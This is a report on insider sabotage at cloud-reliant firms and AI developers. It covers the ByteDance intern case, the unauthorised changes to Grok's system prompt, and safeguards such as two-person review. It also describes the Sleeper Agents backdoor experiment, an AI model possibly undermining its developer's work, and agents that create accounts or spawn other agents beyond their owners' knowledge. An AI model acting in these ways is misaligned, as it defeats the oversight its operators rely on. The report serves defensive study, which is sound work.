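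A cloud administrator can often create, change and delete hundreds of virtual machines with a single credential, while an administrator of physical servers might need a separate login for each one or access to the room where they are kept. Ramesh's access key is an example of such a credential. An access key is in effect a long password for programs, and it may keep working after the employer has closed the person's ordinary login, so the employer has to list keys as well as accounts when someone leaves.

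This kind of concentration is older than the cloud, since Timothy Lloyd brought Omega's programs together on one server before he destroyed them, but many companies now work this way by design. The harm can also spread to customers, as it did to Cisco's customers and to the federal agencies that relied on the Akhters' employer.

Cloud services also increase the number of places where a former employee may still have an account. Potter deleted the district's Facebook page and disabled its management of Apple devices for about a week. SC Media's *Former IT employee sentenced to 21 months for school district cyberattack* adds that in January 2025 he disrupted classes by deleting an IT employee's account in the district's learning software, and later deleted nine Gmail accounts, including the superintendent's. ThaiCERT's *Former U.S. School District IT Employee Sentenced to Prison for 21-Month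 Cyberattack* reports that his attacks lasted more than 21 months. Different companies ran these services, so closing one account would not necessarily have closed the others.

An employer can reduce this problem with **single sign-on**, in which every service accepts the same company login. The employer can then shut a departing worker out of all of them in one step. But whoever controls the login system can also shut out everyone else, much as Schultz did when he reset 2,500 passwords. The few people who administer it therefore need closer supervision than the employer could give everyone.

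An unattended script can delete a list of machines very quickly, but speed doesn't always decide the outcome. The Akhters' deletions took several hours, long enough for an alert colleague to stop them. A provider can also hold deleted data for some days before erasing it, or require a second person to approve the deletion of many machines at once.

Keeney and colleagues suggested letting people reach the most critical systems only from the workplace. Cloud systems are not tied to a workplace, but an employer can still refuse connections from machines it does not recognise. That might have stopped Ramesh, who ran his code from his own Google Cloud account.

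Cloud logging may help with the old problem of administrators who erase the evidence against them. Providers commonly record what administrators do, and the customer's own staff may be unable to edit the provider's copy. The prosecutions do not show how much this helps, because they include only people whom investigators identified. Ordinary network addresses were enough to lead police to Nagaraju, and investigators traced some of Potter's activity to addresses at his later employers.

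Most of the losses in these cases are far larger than those in the 2005 report, in which about three in five organisations lost $20,000 or less. This is weak evidence that cloud attacks cost more, because Schultz and Lu did expensive damage without attacking a cloud provider's machines, and prosecutors are more likely to take up costly cases.

Virtual machines should in principle be easier to recover than the programs Omega had to reconstruct, because a company can store a template of each machine and rebuild hundreds of them automatically. Yet some of Cisco's customers waited up to two weeks for service to be restored. Templates and backups are of little use if the credential that deletes the machines can also delete the templates and backups, so an employer should keep a copy in a separate cloud account that the same administrator cannot reach.

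## How far the pattern describes privileged staff at AI developers

AI developers, the companies that train and run advanced AI models, depend on administrators who run their servers and programmers who can change what those servers do, as the employers in the CERT studies did. They also employ researchers who share large clusters of processors, choose the data a model learns from and test whether the model is safe to release. Two developers, ByteDance and xAI, have publicly blamed staff for tampering with their AI systems. Only the ByteDance case looks much like an aggrieved worker's revenge, and the people involved disagree about most of its details.

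### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu was a graduate student at Peking University and, from 2021, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that two months later, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, the company confirmed it had fired an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models.

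In an internal notice on 5 November, ByteDance told staff that Tian had altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training runs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article from the Chinese news company Phoenix, quotes the notice. ByteDance then sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, or to seek so large a sum. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance said the interference had not affected its official projects or other business.

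People inside ByteDance told 凤凰网 that Tian had at first denied everything, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) reports that Tian gave a different account on a podcast in October 2026, saying he had asked OpenAI's GPT to write a program that stopped or stalled another intern's jobs. His former colleagues replied with a long document, and three of them vouched for it by name. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (凤凰网, 2026) compares the two versions.

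| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | June and July 2024 | About ten days | Four months |
| What it affected | One research project | One intern's programs, about five times | Two projects, one of them a video model that mattered to company strategy |
| Why he did it | He disliked how the team allocated resources | The other intern kept stopping people's programs | They note that the first project was too small for serious competition over processors |

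Tian's colleagues back their version with login records and code, but they are also the people whose work he disrupted. Tian has a strong reason to play the episode down, since his new company has raised nearly $30 million from investors. ByteDance wanted damages from Tian, which gave it a reason to overstate the harm, but it also wanted the public to believe that its main models were unharmed.

Tian's account also involves computing resources. He said on the podcast that he had never been short of processors himself. But he told Bloomberg, in an interview relayed by 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), that he had shut down the other intern's program to free capacity for other researchers. He called it a "vigilante act" and admitted it was wrong.

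The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw a ruling, reported that he also had to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equaled his three years of wages plus some legal costs, so the forfeited wages may already be included in that sum. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

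His case has the grievance that CERT's model starts with, and it may have the inattentive manager too. Tian says that team members had complained to the person in charge about the other intern and that nothing changed. The case lacks much of the rest of the model. He was an intern, not an administrator, he had not lost a job or a promotion, and he acted while he still worked there. He also seems to have hidden any anger well, since his colleagues say he kept joining the meetings where the team tried to work out why its training runs were failing.

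Those failures were hard to explain because a run on many machines can go wrong through hardware, data, settings or code, and the failures often disappeared when the team tried to reproduce them. The colleagues say they spent May to July on the problem. While the team believed the fault was technical, it had little reason to read the login records. On 30 July, someone examining a faulty run happened to find altered code on one machine, whose login records listed only its owner and Tian. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal folder.

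### Changes to Grok's instructions at xAI

xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Both of its incidents involved the **system prompt**, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot ahead of any user's question.

In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, believing it would help (Fortune, 2025). According to eWeek, the employee had seen negative posts on X, and xAI's code reviewers missed the change. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. If Babuschkin's explanation is right, this was a well-meant mistake rather than sabotage, although xAI had an interest in playing down the episode.

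At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, that the change was unauthorised and that its review process "was circumvented". The company did not name anyone or give a motive. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI also did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

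CNN reported that the company had blamed a "rogue employee". That phrase is not in the company's statement, but it appears in a reply Grok generated when a user asked about the incident. Grok's reply is not evidence of who made the change. VentureBeat considered a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment all possible. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes older suspicions that the company's leaders had interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons. If managers ordered the May change, it was not insider sabotage.

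### Theft, leaks and a suspected listening device

Most of the other publicised insider cases at AI developers involve information leaving the company. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

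ByteDance dismissed 114 employees for misconduct of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026. 中新经纬's *字节通报二季度违规案例* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that some used their system access to look up confidential information and pass it to other firms in the industry. One departing employee used an AI tool to turn business information into more than 100 documents, then copied them to a personal account along with internal code.

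In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company called it a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Two weeks later, Wheatley's *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reported that the company had fired a Saudi employee accused of planting a listening device in an executive conference room. If that accusation is true, the act was closer to spying than to sabotage. The employee's nationality is not evidence that a government was involved.

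Theft and leaks may dominate the known cases because they are more common than sabotage at these companies, or because they are easier to recognise. A stolen document found in a rival's office is hard to explain innocently, whereas a sabotaged training run can look like an ordinary failure.

### Comparing the two groups of staff

The table compares the saboteurs in the CERT studies with staff at AI developers. A point is "supported" if at least one documented case shows it, and "argued by analogy" if the evidence comes from other industries or other kinds of misconduct.

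| Point | Saboteurs in the studies | Staff at AI developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly all had privileged access when hired | An intern could disrupt colleagues' training runs | Supported |
| Revenge | Part of the motive for 84% | Tian says he was retaliating against a coworker | Supported, details disputed |
| Moral or political conviction | About one in eight protested against company policy | Alleged disclosure at OpenAI, no known sabotage | Argued by analogy |
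| Money, a state or a rival | The 2005 study left out cases with money as the main motive | Theft at Google, no known sabotage | Argued by analogy |
| Disappointment over computing resources | Disputes over bonuses, promotions and freedom | ByteDance's explanation of Tian's conduct | Supported, details disputed |
| Disappointment over credit | Some wanted respect | No known case | Argued by analogy |
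| Disappointment over safety promises | No equivalent | A dispute at OpenAI, no known sabotage | Argued by analogy |
| Worrying behaviour beforehand | 80% had drawn attention | No reports of any | Unknown |
| Action by current staff | 41% still worked there | ByteDance and xAI | Supported |
| Attack after leaving | 59% had left | No known case | Argued by analogy |
| Disruption that people notice | Most of the damage | Failed runs and strange answers | Supported |
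| Hidden changes to a model, dataset or safety test | Unlikely to reach a court | No confirmed case | Unknown |

Each "supported" in the last column is based on one or two incidents, which is enough to show that something can happen but not to estimate how often.

### Motives that do not look like anger

A person who sabotages a model out of conviction would be hard to recognise with CERT's warning signs. A researcher who came to believe that a model endangers the public and that delaying it is right could like their manager, have excellent reviews and have no dismissal or demotion to set off the attack. The three OpenAI researchers are weak evidence that anyone would go so far, since giving documents to a safety organisation is very different from damaging a system. People with strong principles may also be among the least willing to deceive their colleagues.

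It would be a serious mistake for an employer to treat criticism of the company's safety record as a warning sign. Such criticism is common among people who work on AI safety, so nearly every alarm would be false, as with alarms based on lateness. Researchers who noticed the policy would keep their concerns to themselves, and the company would lose some of the people most likely to tell it about a dangerous model.

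Someone working for a state or a rival would probably resemble the spies whom Band and colleagues compared with saboteurs. He would need to keep his job and his access, so he would have reason to seem content. Support from a manager would not change his mind, but a second person checking his work might still catch him. A rival usually gains more by copying a model than by breaking it. Sabotage would make more sense for a state that is far behind and wants to slow the leader down, but no public case shows a state doing this through a developer's own staff.

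### Processors, credit and promises about safety

Disappointment over processors fits CERT's idea of an unmet expectation well. A researcher without enough processors cannot do the work, and the company may change the allocation at any time. According to Tian's former colleagues, ByteDance decided in April 2024 to invest more in video generation and gradually moved processors to a project called Goku. They say Goku then became the main target of the interference. Such a shift leaves some researchers with fewer processors and, unlike a missed promotion, can happen several times a year.

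Moore and colleagues' advice to set expectations early applies here almost unchanged. A team can publish how many processors each person gets, who may change the shares and how to appeal. It can also set up the cluster so that nobody can stop or alter another person's job without special permission. If Tian is right about the other intern, that rule would have restrained them both, whatever their motives.

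Lack of credit is a less likely grievance. Authorship matters a great deal to researchers, and one left off an important paper could be as angry as an administrator passed over for promotion. But Tian, the one documented saboteur, did receive recognition. In December 2024, days after the court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit, a paper with Tian as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

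The older cases have no real counterpart to AI developers' promises about safety. Some people join a developer because it has publicly promised to put safety first. If they later conclude that it has broken that promise, many of them may be disappointed at once, and a manager cannot resolve this by explaining that they misunderstood their job descriptions. In CERT's model, an employer can correct an employee's expectations, but here the employer may have to change its own conduct or openly admit that its policy has changed.

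### Current staff and former staff

Many of CERT's recommendations concern the weeks around a dismissal. ByteDance seems to have handled this period well. Tian said the company removed his access soon after it found him out, and that he could no longer even open its messaging software. Whichever of the three accounts is correct, the damage had already happened by then.

All the known tampering at AI developers apparently came from people who still worked there. This may be because interfering with a research project requires knowing what is running that week and on which machines, whereas a former administrator can delete a database with one old password. It could also be chance, since there are so few cases. A former employee whose key still works could delete a developer's virtual machines, as Sudhish Ramesh did at Cisco, so the departure checklist is still needed even without a known example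 at an AI developer.

Cutting off access before a dismissal does nothing about a trusted staff member who has no plans to leave. The useful controls in that case operate every day: a second person's approval, permissions that match the job, and logs that the staff member cannot edit.

### Damage that no failure reveals

The crash at Omega Engineering was obvious at once, but an AI developer might never get such a clear sign of sabotage. A model learns its behaviour from its training data, so a person who altered the data could make the model slightly worse at some task or give it a habit that appears only in certain situations, and the training run would still finish normally. Someone who altered a safety test could make a dangerous model appear safe, also without triggering an error message.

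Researchers have shown in the laboratory that the first kind of damage is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. It is in effect a logic bomb, but nobody can find it by reading the model's files, which contain billions of numbers and no readable instructions. The experiment does not show that an insider could do the same to a commercial model unnoticed, because the researchers controlled the whole process and did not have to hide their work from colleagues.

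Tian's former colleagues say he gave the team a publicly available model to try out and presented it as the product of his own project. They say his real model was performing badly, and that they discovered the substitution only when they reviewed the project afterwards. 凤凰网 had received no response from Tian or ByteDance when it published the claim. If the claim is true, his aim would have been to look successful, not to do harm, but it would still show that a team of specialists can spend time testing the wrong model without realising it.

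A developer can easily guard against a switched model by comparing the checksum of the model it safety-tests with that of the model it releases. The checksums can still match if the model was damaged during training, so people outside the original team also need to rerun the important tests with their own copies of the questions. Retraining a large model from a trusted copy of the data would be a stronger check, but it is so expensive that a developer would do it only with good reason for suspicion.

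### What developers' safeguards cover

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024 by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, is the best-known public guide to protecting AI models from insiders and outsiders. It examines how someone might steal a model's **weights**, the numbers the model has learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. The report describes 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable states. It advises developers to keep the weights in a few closely controlled places, let fewer people reach them and set up a programme against insider threats.

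Developers adopted parts of RAND's security guidance. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to say how well it should protect more capable models from theft. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It required two people to authorise access to the model's weights and began to limit how fast data could leave its systems. But the standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, a group that would often include the people best placed to sabotage a model.

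These policies deal mainly with theft, and a control against theft may do nothing about sabotage.

| Safeguard | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on outgoing data | Slows the copying of weights | None, because the change happens inside |
| Fewer people with access | Helps | Helps |
| Two people to authorise access to the weights | Helps | Helps only if the rule also covers changes to data, code and tests |
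| Review of every change to a system prompt | None | Helps, if nobody can bypass it |
| Publication of system prompts | None | Lets outsiders notice altered instructions |
| Repetition of safety tests by a separate team | None | Can expose a false result |

xAI's promises after the May incident are unusual because they were a direct response to tampering. It said it would publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers. Publication is a good idea, since in February it was users who had found the offending line. But a prompt is the easiest part of an AI system to inspect. The same promises would not help against altered training data, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

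In AI developers' safety reports, "sabotage" usually refers to acts by AI models rather than by staff. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report, for example, considers whether Claude Opus 4 might undermine the company's work. Some of the resulting defences should also work against people. A reviewer can look for harmful changes to training code without knowing whether a model or an engineer wrote them. However, monitoring that covers only AI models would miss an engineer who made the change by hand.

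### One departing engineer

An **AI agent** is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as restarting failed training runs or editing code. Suppose an engineer who runs part of a training cluster resigns. She has a personal account and a badge, knows two shared passwords, has written a dozen scheduled jobs and has several agents working for her. Her employer closes her personal account on her last day.

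| Access path | Does closing her account close it? | What else the employer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Her own login | Yes, for new logins | End sessions that are still open |
| Shared passwords | No | Change them and tell the remaining users |
| Jobs that run under her account | Usually, and useful work may stop | Read them and give them to someone else beforehand |
| Jobs that run under a shared account | No | Find out which ones she wrote and read them |
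| Agents that use her login | Partly, since they may hold keys that still work | Cancel the keys and stop the agents |
| Agents with accounts of their own | No | Find each one, check its instructions and appoint a new owner |

The researchers would have recognized the first four rows in 2005. Agents differ from scheduled jobs because nobody has written out in advance everything they will do. An agent told to keep training runs going might, for good reasons, create an account, save a password or start a second agent. The system may record the agent as the account's creator, so a search for accounts that the engineer created would miss it. In the terms of the MERIT simulation, this increases the number of access paths unknown to the engineer's managers, even though she meant no harm and may not know about the paths herself.

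She might also be able to direct an agent without logging in. If the agent takes instructions from a mailbox or shared document that she can still write to, it may keep acting on her instructions with the employer's permissions. The employer therefore has to check who can instruct each agent, as well as what it can access.

This is an argument by analogy, because no publicised case involves a former employee's AI agent. The precautions are worth taking anyway, since they also prevent accidents. Every agent should have its own identity, a named human owner, only the permissions its task requires, and keys that expire unless the owner renews them. Anything an agent creates should also carry the owner's name. When an engineer resigns, her manager could then list all her agents within a few minutes. Without these records, the manager would have to search the cluster and could not be sure of finding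 them all.

Some of these agents may be doing work the company depends on, so stopping them all at once could interrupt a training run that has cost millions of dollars. If she is leaving on good terms, the safest course is to hand them over one at a time while she is still there to explain what they do.

### Code written by AI and approved by a person

When an engineer writes a change and a colleague reviews it, sabotage gets through only if both are careless or dishonest. If an AI agent writes the change on the engineer's instructions and the same engineer approves it, the record may still list an author and a reviewer, but only one person was involved. A company can therefore lose its two-person approval without anyone deciding to end it.

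The arrangement also gives a saboteur a better excuse. The programmer who scattered the letter "i" through customers' data had to use his project leader's computer to hide his involvement. An engineer who approves a harmful change by an agent can say that the model made a mistake and he failed to notice, which happens often enough to be believable. Investigators would need to know what he had asked the agent to do, so a developer should store the instructions given to agents, along with the code they produce, where the engineers cannot edit them. This record has limits, because an engineer could wait for the agent to make a dangerous mistake and then knowingly approve it.

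The volume of changes also makes review difficult. An engineer who wrote ten changes a week may now approve a hundred, and he cannot read them all with the same care. xAI's reviewers missed a single sentence in plain English. Other AI models can help because they can read every change, which no human team could do, and boredom doesn't affect them. But someone has to configure those models and decide which of their warnings to ignore. If the engineers under review do this, they can weaken the checks on their own work, just as an administrator who controls his own logs can hide what he did.

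AI also makes sabotage tools easier to make. By his own account, Tian had GPT write the program that stalled his colleague's jobs. He was a skilled programmer and could have written it himself, so the model probably saved him only time. It might be more help to an angry employee who has access but can't program. But most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study used simple methods, and they needed access above all.

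An AI developer can restore review by a second person with a rule that whoever instructs an agent may not approve its work. Applying this rule to every change would use up much of the time that the agents save. The rule is much easier to justify for training code, datasets and safety tests, where a harmful change could go unnoticed for months. The company could let engineers approve routine changes alone if mistakes are easy to detect and reverse.
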